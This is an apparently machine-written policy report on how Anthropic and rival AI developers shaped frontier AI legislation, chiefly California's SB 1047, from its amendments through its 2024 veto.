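# How safety-focused AI developers influenced frontier AI legislation, 2024 to 2026

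## Frontier developers, their voluntary safety policies, and how to judge influence on a law

Frontier AI legislation regulates the most capable AI models, which only a few companies can afford to train. It is mainly meant to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a large cyberattack or escaping its operators' control. California and New York enacted such laws in 2025, Illinois legislators approved another in 2026, and the European Union produced a code of practice for similar models under its AI Act. The US federal government tried to stop the states. The companies that would have to obey these rules also tried to shape them. One of them, Anthropic, called for regulation of its own industry while lobbying over the details, and observers disagree about what it changed and for whose benefit.

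A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. Legislators often identify these models by the computing power and cost of training them. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, set thresholds of 10^26 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) and $100 million in training costs. The main case here is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees. The comparison cases are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta (the owner of Facebook), and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company).

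In this context, a "safety-focused developer" is one that gives reducing catastrophic risk as a main reason for its existence, as Anthropic does. Not everyone accepts the label. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic in the same category as Google and Meta. The better reason to study Anthropic is that it put its requests in writing. It sent legislators lists of the changes it wanted, and in 2025 it published model rules for them to adopt. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared frontier AI laws in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026). It included Anthropic's proposal and left out Google's and OpenAI's frameworks, partly because Anthropic had written its text for lawmakers.

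### How a safety framework works

Most of these laws are built around safety frameworks, a type of document that the companies themselves invented. A safety framework is a company's published plan for testing its models for catastrophic risk and acting on the results. Anthropic released its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. In version 1.0, Anthropic defined a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels, under which laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous germs.

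The procedure has four steps. The company first defines a capability threshold, which is a capability that would make a model dangerous. The summary in AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* gives two examples, helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and doing research and development autonomously. The company then tests each new model for that capability. If the model reaches the threshold, the company must apply stricter safeguards, which Anthropic divides into deployment standards for the model in use and security standards for protecting the model itself. Finally, the company decides whether to release the model or hold it back until the safeguards are ready. Under the October 2024 version, all of Anthropic's models at the time were at level 2, and the dangerous capabilities would have moved a model to level 3.

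The last step is the one that can cost a company money. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic singled out its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. It dropped that unilateral pledge in February 2026. Nobody outside the company could have enforced the pledge, because under a voluntary framework the developer picks the threshold, designs the test, interprets the result and decides whether to release the model.

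The early frameworks were also rough. In a letter to the California Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) said that its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting its policy, yet applying it to a product launch for the first time still revealed many ambiguities. Anthropic compared such documents to "wet clay" and concluded that the state should not yet prescribe their contents. One could as easily conclude that documents this unsettled needed an outside check.

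Anthropic said in 2023 that it would like all frontier developers to adopt safety policies like its own, and chief executive Dario Amodei presented its policy at the UK AI Safety Summit that November (Amodei, 2023, *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*). The October 2024 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still listed "exportable" among its aims. By then OpenAI had a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind had a Frontier Safety Framework.

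Governments took up the idea at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to the UK government, each framework would describe the risks that the company deemed "intolerable" unless mitigated. If no mitigation could keep a risk below that threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". However, each company decides for itself what is intolerable, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies signed later.

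Legislators then made the promise a legal requirement. CSIS compared six state bills with the EU code, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal, and found the same four obligations in all nine: write a safety framework, publish it, assess each model's risks, and reduce them. CSIS also found that the most demanding state bills failed while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" became law.

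Anthropic cannot be credited with all of this, although it says its policy was the first of its kind in the industry. Rival companies and the governments at Seoul took up the form before it reached most of the statutes, so by 2025 a legislator could have borrowed it without speaking to anyone at Anthropic. Starting a practice that later becomes law is a kind of influence, but it differs from getting a clause into a bill, and evidence for one does little to establish the other.

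### The seat-at-the-table argument

Anthropic builds a technology that it describes as potentially catastrophic. One common defence of that choice is that a careful company at the frontier gains expertise, credibility and access to lawmakers that an outside group lacks, and that laws are better as a result.

In its letter to the Assembly, for example, Anthropic objected that the state agencies proposed in SB 1047 would lack firsthand experience of developing frontier models, which Anthropic could offer. It also reported that it had applied its policy to two major product launches and found the burden reasonable for any company able to spend $100 million on a model. A campaign group can argue that safety testing is affordable, but not from experience of paying for it.

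A developer's support for a law may also matter because it breaks an industry consensus against it. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose models. One expert thought that "by far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus", because governments so often defer to it. If that is right, a single large developer that supports a rule takes away its rivals' best argument against it, that no serious company could operate under it. This is probably a safety-focused developer's most valuable contribution, and no outside group can make it.

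The first objection concerns expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, argues that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant technology companies, which "are not disinterested". A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that experts from a cryptocurrency company had given a hearing a mixture of helpful information and information that suited the company. The staffer also thought that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", where officials are bound to lose.

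*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. Citations alone are not enough to judge what a developer contributes, because its most useful knowledge may be an unpublished test result, which a citation count would miss.

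The other difficulty is that developers rely on investors and cloud companies for the enormous sums needed to train frontier models. These funders expect a return, which limits what a developer's policy staff can advocate. A company in this position can plausibly campaign for rules it already follows, but it seems much less likely to campaign for a rule that would block its next model.

Access to policymakers also does not distinguish careful companies from careless ones, since Meta and Google have it too. Wei and colleagues cite separate counts in which industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023 and accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission that year. For the argument to succeed, Anthropic must have used its access to win something of public value that outside groups wanted and could not have won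 without its help. Even then, that gain would have to be weighed against whatever Anthropic's presence adds to the race between developers, which no study of legislation can measure.

### What counts as regulatory capture

The opposite reading of the same facts is that Anthropic wanted laws that serve Anthropic. This is usually called regulatory capture. Samuel Huntington and other scholars were already describing it in the 1950s, but the most influential version comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler. His 1971 article, *The theory of economic regulation*, proposed that an industry, as a rule, acquires regulation that works "primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

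Stigler illustrated his approach with the quota on oil imports, which cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices. He asked why the oil industry had not simply requested cash, and answered that every new refiner would have claimed a share of a cash subsidy, whereas a quota protected existing firms. He then hypothesized that any industry with enough political power will seek to control entry. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

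Stigler also held that one should infer the purpose of a law from its effects. Find who gained, and you have found whom the law was for. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that this habit has done a good deal of damage. Every regulation moves money from someone to someone else, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. On their definition, capture occurs when an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To prove it one has to:

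1. offer a model of the public interest that an opponent could show to be wrong;
2. show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. show that the industry meant this to happen and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Neither a motive to capture a regulator nor a benefit from regulation is enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would come to share the railroads' view and could be useful to them. They conclude that the letter proves only that one interested man expected capture, although scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission. The same caution applies to anything an AI executive writes about how a law might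 help the company.

They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new system, from weak capture, where special interests have reduced the benefits of a law that is still worth having. They suspect that much capture is weak. A finding that Anthropic shaped a law in its own favour would therefore not show that the law should be repealed.

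Mixed motives are normal in this area. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the standard account in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, published in 1983 while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. In his example, Baptists want bars and liquor stores shut on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers want the same because it increases their illegal sales. The law passes because both groups support it. In AI policy, the safety groups would be the Baptists. Anthropic doesn't fit neatly into either role, because it makes the moral case and might also benefit commercially. No one outside the company can observe which consideration moved it, which is a good reason to judge it by what it asked for and what happened.

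Defining the public interest is the hardest part of judging influence on a law. In 17 expert interviews, Wei and colleagues collected 14 different goals for AI regulation, but preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews. A workable test is whether a frontier AI law lowers the risk of catastrophe without shutting out competitors who could meet a reasonable standard of care. This test is open to challenge, as Carpenter and Moss require.

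### The entry-barrier charge and the dilution charge

Two accusations against safety-focused developers go under the name of capture, and they contradict each other.

The entry-barrier charge is that these companies want strict rules because smaller rivals, or developers who release their models' weights for anyone to download, cannot afford to comply. It applies Stigler's theory to AI, and it is what the White House AI adviser David Sacks had in mind when he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025. If the charge is correct, we would expect Anthropic to have pushed for low size thresholds, licences, expensive paperwork and duties that fall on start-ups.

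The dilution charge is that the companies weaken the rules until the law requires little beyond what they already do. Carpenter and Moss call this kind of influence corrosive capture, and think that most of the capture alleged in recent decades is of this type. A law weakened in this way would probably have high thresholds, let companies choose the content of their frameworks, impose small fines, and give the state few powers to act before harm occurs.

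Most of the AI policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in January and February 2024 feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed the use of regulation against competitors, and one of them thought it made no sense to worry about entry barriers "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Most also denied that industry had already captured US AI policy. These opinions come from a small group and predate the fight over SB 1047, so they are more useful for deciding what to look for than for establishing what happened. Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances of what they class as capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, with "regulation stifles innovation" among the most common justifications, but they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

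Both charges could be true at once if a large company gets its existing practices written into law. A former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues that such a company may want this because it would face no new costs while its competitors had to catch up. The law would then demand little of the company that backed it and more of the others. Whether it shuts anyone out depends on how small a company it covers, which is usually clear from the text.

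Harm to small firms doesn't settle the matter either. In Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman accepts that some rules protect health or safety even though they burden small firms more. Large drug companies can afford to prove a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small ones can, but few people would drop the requirement for that reason.

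Federal preemption can also dilute regulation. Preemption means that a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one, in this case Congress overriding the states. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling forbids them to go further. Carpenter and Moss describe preemption as a favourite means of deregulation under President George W. Bush, and point to federal banking agencies that exempted national banks from state mortgage laws in the years before the financial crisis. Whether preemption dilutes regulation depends on how the federal standard compares with the state laws it displaces. A strong national rule could replace several weak state ones, but Congress could also ban state rules without writing any of its own.

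### Four tests of influence

Before asking whether Anthropic captured a law, one has to know whether it influenced the law at all. Four questions help, and they apply equally to the company's boasts and its critics' accusations:

1. Does the text match what the company asked for?
2. Does the timing fit?
3. Do the people who drafted the law credit the company?
4. Did others ask for the same thing?

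Matches between a developer's requests and a law's text are the easiest evidence of influence to find and to overrate. Tran and colleagues repeat Carpenter's warning that a rule can suit a group without that group having captured it, and cite large studies of public comments that found at best weak links between requests and final rules. The result also depends on which of a developer's documents is compared with the law. CSIS found security measures, such as protection of a model's weights against theft, in every framework it examined except Anthropic's proposal to legislators. Drafters can't have taken that duty from the proposal, but Anthropic's internal policy has contained security standards for years. A match in specific, unusual wording or an unusual figure is much stronger evidence than a match in general approach.

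Timing is mostly useful for ruling out claims of influence. A company's request did not cause a change to a bill that was made before the request. When the change came afterward, the company is still only one possible cause, especially late in a legislative session, when many groups make their demands in the same few weeks.

Credit from the drafters is better evidence, because they know what they were reading when they changed the text. But they also have other reasons to give it. A legislator accused of wrecking an industry benefits from naming a developer who approves of the bill. Federal agencies show a similar pattern. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. The study's author thinks agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect their rules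 in court. A company's claim about its own importance deserves even less weight.

Both admirers and critics tend to skip the question of who else made the same request. If Google, Meta, the trade associations and several universities all wanted a clause gone, Anthropic's letter may have made no difference to its removal. The best evidence of influence that public documents are likely to provide is a case where Anthropic was the only large developer to ask for something and the drafters then did it. In other cases, many groups asked for a change but legislators acted only once a developer joined them. The seat-at-the-table argument could be right in those cases even though the request was common, but checking it requires the dates and the drafters' own accounts.

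## SB 1047 in California, from amendments to veto, February to September 2024

SB 1047 suits those four tests because the list of changes Anthropic sent to legislators and the drafts from before and after it are all public and can be compared. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that promote it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. All three are advocacy groups, and none trains frontier models.

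### The bill as introduced

The original version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. Legislators later added the $100 million cost condition.

Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability". This meant an ability to help cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or other harm of similar severity, where the harm would be much harder to cause without the model. A developer that could rule this out certified as much under penalty of perjury and escaped most of the remaining duties. Any other developer had to:

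1. secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol, which is the bill's name for a safety framework;
2. refrain from training if there was still an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
3. test the trained model for hazardous capabilities;
4. add safeguards before release, and hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained;
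5. certify its compliance every year, and report any safety incident within 72 hours.

The sequence resembles Anthropic's own policy, except that the state would have had a say in it. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or that its safeguards would prevent critical harm. The standard was demanding because it concerned the outcome. Even a careful developer could be unable to give the assurance, since nobody had a reliable way to show that a large model lacked a dangerous ability.

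A new Frontier Model Division within the state's Department of Technology would have overseen all this. It would have reviewed the annual certificates, accredited outside auditors and charged fees to cover its costs. It would also have issued guidance that developers would have had to implement, along with federal guidance and industry best practice, so a small state office could in effect have written binding technical rules for frontier models.

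The attorney general could sue over any violation. Even if no one had been harmed, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and 30% for later violations. Anthropic would call this pre-harm enforcement, meaning the state's power to penalise or stop a developer for inadequate precautions before any harm has occurred. A court could grant an injunction, including an order to delete the model, only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

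Some of the bill's provisions were less directly related to preventing catastrophe. It would have required cloud companies to collect identifying information from any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model. It would also have required both cloud companies and developers to publish uniform price lists. Another section provided for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

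### What changed before Anthropic's letter

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* page lists eight amended versions of SB 1047 between 20 March and 3 July. Anthropic's letter of 23 July cannot have caused any of those changes, although the company may have made private requests earlier.

The most important of them made the bill cover a new model only if the computing power used to train it cost more than $100 million. The California Legislature's 8 April version lacked this condition, but the bill included it by June. It did more than any later amendment to keep start-ups out of the bill. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reported in *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* that Wiener made the June changes to address industry groups' concerns. The provision that most clearly answers the entry-barrier charge was therefore in the bill weeks before Anthropic put its requests in writing.

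Other changes in June made the bill stricter. The Assembly's privacy committee removed the exemption for developers who certified in advance that their model was harmless. The California Chamber of Commerce had called that exemption a catch-22, because a developer would have to test a model to know whether it qualified but could not train the model until it knew. The committee resolved this by applying the duties to every covered model. The committee also replaced the instruction to "refrain" from releasing an unreasonably risky model with a plain prohibition. From 2028, developers would need a certificate from an accredited outside auditor to release a covered model.

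The committee made one concession to open-source developers, who publish their models for others to modify. These developers had feared that the shutdown rule would require them to control copies running on other people's machines, so the committee limited the rule to copies under the developer's own control.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the requirements "not onerous", partly because the developers already claimed to carry out similar procedures. Its analysis also records that Wiener had agreed in June to keep working on the enforcement provisions with the Assembly's judiciary committee. Some change to enforcement was therefore likely whatever Anthropic did, although Anthropic's letter shows that the July text still allowed fines where no harm had occurred.

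The bill passed easily in the full Senate on 21 May (32 to 1), the privacy committee on 18 June (8 to 0) and the judiciary committee on 2 July (9 to 1), according to LegiScan's *Votes*. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, were already opposing it.

### The letter of 23 July

Hank Dempsey, who led Anthropic's state and local policy work, addressed the letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the last committee to consider the bill before a vote of the full Assembly. He described the company's position as "support if amended". Anthropic did not support the bill as written, would support it if legislators made every change it requested, and "may or may not" support it if they made only some of them.

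Anthropic wanted to keep what it called the bill's safety core and rebuild the enforcement around it. Its plan had three parts:

1. A company developing a model that costs more than $100 million to train must publish a safety and security protocol, but the state neither prescribes nor enforces the contents.
2. Before any harm occurs, the state checks only that the company has published its protocol and is honest about following it.
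3. If a catastrophe occurs and a protocol that fell short of best practice materially contributed to it, the developer shares the liability, even if someone else misused the model.

The detailed list of amendments was slightly broader than this summary. The amendments would also have let the state act against a company that failed to implement its protocol, and against imminent catastrophic risks.

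Anthropic called this deterrence. It argued mainly that the state might be wrong about which precautions work, and that early rules could then lock the industry into bad ones. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the people who know the models best, gives them a reason to choose well, and needs no new agency. Anthropic thought the plan should appeal even to honest sceptics, who "can choose not to mitigate against risks they don't believe in".

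The liability clause was a real concession for a developer to offer. Anthropic contrasted AI developers with laptop manufacturers. No court blames the manufacturer when a terrorist plans an attack on a laptop, it reasoned, because the manufacturer had no realistic way to prevent it. An AI developer can train its model to refuse, so Anthropic concluded that the developer owes the public a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. The California Chamber of Commerce argued instead that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm. On this point Anthropic was asking for more developer responsibility than the trade groups would accept, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that it was simply trying to weaken the bill.

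The obvious objection to the plan is that it gives up most of the state's power to prevent a catastrophe, which is the purpose of the bill. In its June analysis, the privacy committee had quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harm. The warning does not quite fit Anthropic's plan, because the law would already be in force and only the penalty would wait for harm. But the penalty is a developer's reason to obey, and there are several reasons to doubt that a delayed one would be enough.

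Liability is weakest as an incentive for the disasters SB 1047 was about, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. The bill's definition of critical harm started at mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and the worst cases Anthropic describes would bankrupt any developer long before it had compensated the victims. The standard is also partly circular. If companies write their own protocols and best practice emerges from them, an industry that is careless as a whole will be held to a lax standard. Anthropic said that sceptics who decline to take precautions do so "at their own peril", but most of the people in danger work elsewhere.

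Anthropic would presumably reply that its proposal kept a power to act on imminent risks. That power has some value, but it is less clear who would have used it, because the company also wanted to abolish the only state office responsible for understanding frontier models. The attorney general's lawyers would have had to recognise an imminent catastrophe in a field where Anthropic said even specialists were still working out the basics.

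### What the August amendments adopted

On 15 August the Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments from Wiener. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the final text that both houses passed two weeks later.

| Anthropic's request, 23 July | Final text, end of August | Result |
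|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | No such division | Adopted |
| Give the Government Operations Agency only a power to raise the size threshold | The agency can move the computing threshold either way, issues safety guidance and writes binding rules for auditors | Partly adopted |
| Before harm, enforce only publication, implementation, honesty and imminent risks | Main fines require harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions are available for any violation | Partly adopted |
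| Leave the protocol's contents to the company | The company writes it, but it must cover nine listed points and meet a duty of reasonable care | Partly adopted |
| Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | One of four listed factors | Adopted |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the division | Redacted version published; the attorney general can demand the full one | Adopted |
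| Remove references to perjury | A signed statement of compliance, with no mention of perjury | Adopted |
| Delete the uniform pricing rule | Deleted | Adopted |
| Treat a modified model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Above $10 million, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | Partly adopted |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | Neither remedy named | Partly adopted |
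| Delete the identity checks on cloud customers | Kept | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours | Refused |
| Protect only developers' own employees as whistleblowers, and only over false statements or breaches of the protocol | Covers contractors, and dangerous models even where no law is broken | Refused, apart from lighter duties for contractors |
| Drop the catch-all category of critical harm and exclude military and intelligence work | Catch-all kept, no such exclusion in the definition | Refused |

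Anthropic told the governor that the result was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". That is fair by count, but some rows matter far more than others.

The change to fines mattered most. Under the final text, the attorney general could collect the main penalty only for a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, that means $10 million and then $30 million, on top of any damages. A developer that never published a protocol would apparently have faced no such fine until harm occurred or was imminent. Anthropic's plan would have let the state penalise that failure immediately, so on this point the drafters weakened the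 bill further than Anthropic had asked. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the sponsors, explained that the new limit responded to stakeholders' worries about premature enforcement.

The February and June versions allowed an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent threat, but the final text omits that condition. According to Calvin, the drafters were aligning the bill with existing California law, which already reserves injunctions for acts that threaten irreparable injury. Anthropic still considered the change a possible "vector for overreach". Since the final text also kept the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, the attorney general could have asked a judge to stop a release. The objection that deterrence removes prevention therefore applies more strongly to the changes Anthropic requested than to the bill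 legislators passed.

The final bill also kept audits, which Anthropic had not asked for. The June text would have required developers to get an auditor's certificate before releasing a model, starting in 2028. The final version dropped that condition and instead required developers to undergo an outside audit every year from January 2026 and publish a redacted report.

The standard of care changed from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", which Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) describes as well established in common law. A court would now ask whether the developer had acted as a reasonable person would, rather than whether it could vouch for the result. Anthropic had criticised the old phrase in its letter and used the new one in its proposed clause on liability. But reasonable care is such a common legal standard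 that a drafter seeking a softer one would probably have chosen it anyway.

Wiener's team had the idea of making a protocol's quality relevant to liability before Anthropic made it central to its letter. The February bill already required the Frontier Model Division to draft jury instructions that considered whether a developer's protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of its peers, and the final text uses the same three adjectives. Anthropic may have persuaded legislators to move the idea into the statute itself, where a judge would have to consider it.

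The best textual evidence of direct influence is the bill's $10 million threshold for treating a heavily modified model as new. In June the bill based this definition solely on computing power. Anthropic proposed a threshold of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater, and in August the drafters added the $10 million figure but not the 10% alternative. For work that passed the computing threshold, someone modifying a model that had cost $1 billion would have been exempt up to $100 million under Anthropic's version and up to $10 million under the bill. Calvin presents the figure as protection for open-source developers, and someone else could have suggested such a round number. Still, the change favoured people who adapt other companies' models, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the entry-barrier charge were right.

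The publication requirement is the clearest case of a request from Anthropic giving the public something new. Earlier versions of the bill required developers to send their protocols to a state office. Anthropic asked for a public version, and the August text required one. Calvin describes this as a consequence of abolishing the division that was to receive the protocols, so the public's gain came with the loss of a specialist office that would have read them.

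### Who got the credit

Wiener, who drafted the bill, said that the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account (*This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears*, Los Angeles Times, 2024), and the timing fits his statement. Calvin more broadly credits conversations with industry, academic and open-source groups, without singling out any company. He attributes the removal of uniform pricing to start-ups and larger companies, and the removal of the division to people who worried about institutional overhead.

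Both men had reasons to put it as they did. Wiener needed a frontier developer on his side, while a safety group gains little from saying that a developer rewrote its bill. Still, their statements are compatible, and together they suggest that Anthropic was one of the main influences on the August package, though other groups wanted several of the same changes.

Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained in a letter to lawmakers that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Anthropic had a similar argument, that best practices were too immature to prescribe, but it also sent in seven pages of proposed fixes. About two weeks later, Kevin McKinley, Meta's state policy manager, told the Los Angeles Times that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". Legislators may have adopted Anthropic's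 version of this common complaint because it came with proposed wording.

Russell Wald, the deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, called the amendments "more about optics than substance" and thought they appeased a couple of leading AI companies while doing little for academics and open-source developers. His first criticism understates the change to fines, which altered what the state could do. His second is harder to assess, because the $10 million threshold helped open-source developers, but anyone openly releasing a new covered model still had to take reasonable care over what others might do with it.

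### "Likely outweigh": the letter of 21 August

Six days after the amendments, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved, to the point where we believe its benefits likely ...", but added that Anthropic was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024). He did not say in the letter that the company supported the bill, or ask Newsom to sign it. The trade press went further, as in Campus Technology's headline, *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*.

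Amodei's comment on cost was probably his most useful one for the bill's supporters. He thought compliance was likely to be feasible for companies like Anthropic, and noted that the thresholds largely exempted smaller ones. He praised the bill for making companies adopt protocols and tell the truth about them, and for tying their liability to the protocols' quality. As drawbacks, he listed the injunctions, the complicated relationship between the auditors and the Government Operations Agency, and the requests that legislators had refused.

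Amodei told Newsom that the details of a protocol were up to the company, which was a generous description. Companies could choose their own tests and safeguards, but the bill listed nine things that every protocol had to do, such as specifying protections adequate to meet the duty of care and describing when the developer would shut a model down. If courts had adopted Amodei's reading, the bill would have been weaker than its text suggests.

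Amodei's timelines in the letter also raise a difficulty for Anthropic's own case. He thought that serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years, and that prescriptive rules might start to make sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices had settled. Serious misuse could therefore become possible before prescriptive rules made sense. Anthropic's answer was that adaptable regulation, such as audits and liability, could cover the interval. Amodei warned that transparency alone would let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. That warning is in tension with his complaint about audits, although he objected mostly that the audit rules were ambiguous.

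Legislators amended the bill for the last time on 22 August, the day after this letter. The final text still contains the injunctions, the cloud checks, the 72-hour deadline and the broad whistleblower clause, so the letter's list of remaining concerns did not prompt the amendment.

### The other developers

Even this hedged verdict set Anthropic apart from its large competitors. Campus Technology lists OpenAI, Meta, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the bill's opponents. They objected that the thresholds and liability rules would hold back innovation and burden smaller developers, and that the state should regulate misuse instead of models. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in a letter to Wiener, sent the same week as Amodei's to Newsom, that rules of this kind belonged at the federal level. Google also disapproved,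 according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

Meta had the most at stake among the developers because it released its Llama models openly. McKinley said that the company shared Wiener's goals but worried about the bill's effect on open-source innovation. The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open development, argued that the shutdown requirement could freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level because developers cannot shut down copies that others have downloaded. The June amendments had largely dealt with that problem. But a developer that publishes its model weights still cannot withdraw them or supervise their use, so a duty to prevent catastrophic misuse is harder for it to meet than for a company like Anthropic, which keeps its models on its own servers.

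Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have been covered by the bill, wrote on X in late August that California should probably pass it. His endorsement was plainer than Amodei's, though he had no comparable role in drafting the text. Employees of the laboratories also disagreed with most of their employers. The privacy committee had opened its June analysis with a public letter from current and former OpenAI staff, who warned that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". That letter took no position on SB 1047, but in September more than a hundred current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed another that urged Newsom to sign the bill.

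In its letter, Anthropic contradicted its rivals on the most important point, the burden of compliance, which partly fits the argument that a developer's support can break an industry consensus. But Anthropic also described the bill's remaining enforcement powers as worrying, so opponents could quote the letter too.

### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the amended version the next day by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Wicks, who had received Anthropic's July letter, voted for the bill in the Assembly (FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*).

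Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that it selected models by their cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

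Almost none of this concerns what Anthropic had negotiated over. The company had accepted a threshold based on size and wanted the state to be able only to raise it, which would have left even more of the smaller models uncovered. If Newsom meant what he wrote, he would have had the same objection to the bill with all of Anthropic's amendments, and to the stricter July version.

Newsom may have had other reasons for the veto. On 15 August, the day the bill was amended, eight California Democrats in Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to urge him to veto it if it passed. Some of the world's largest technology companies were also lobbying against the bill in their home state. This pressure gave him an incentive to justify a veto by saying that the bill did not go far enough, and his stated reason reads a little that way. But even if lobbying explains the veto, that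 does not suggest Anthropic's amendments were any more effective, because the companies lobbying against the bill had not accepted them as a compromise.

### Whether Anthropic rescued the bill or weakened it

Supporters of Anthropic's approach can argue that it made it possible for the bill to pass. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that some of the August changes might make passage more likely. Wicks's committee, which could have stopped the bill, approved it with the amendments. A week before the vote, Amodei's letter gave undecided members a frontier developer's assurance that the burden was manageable.

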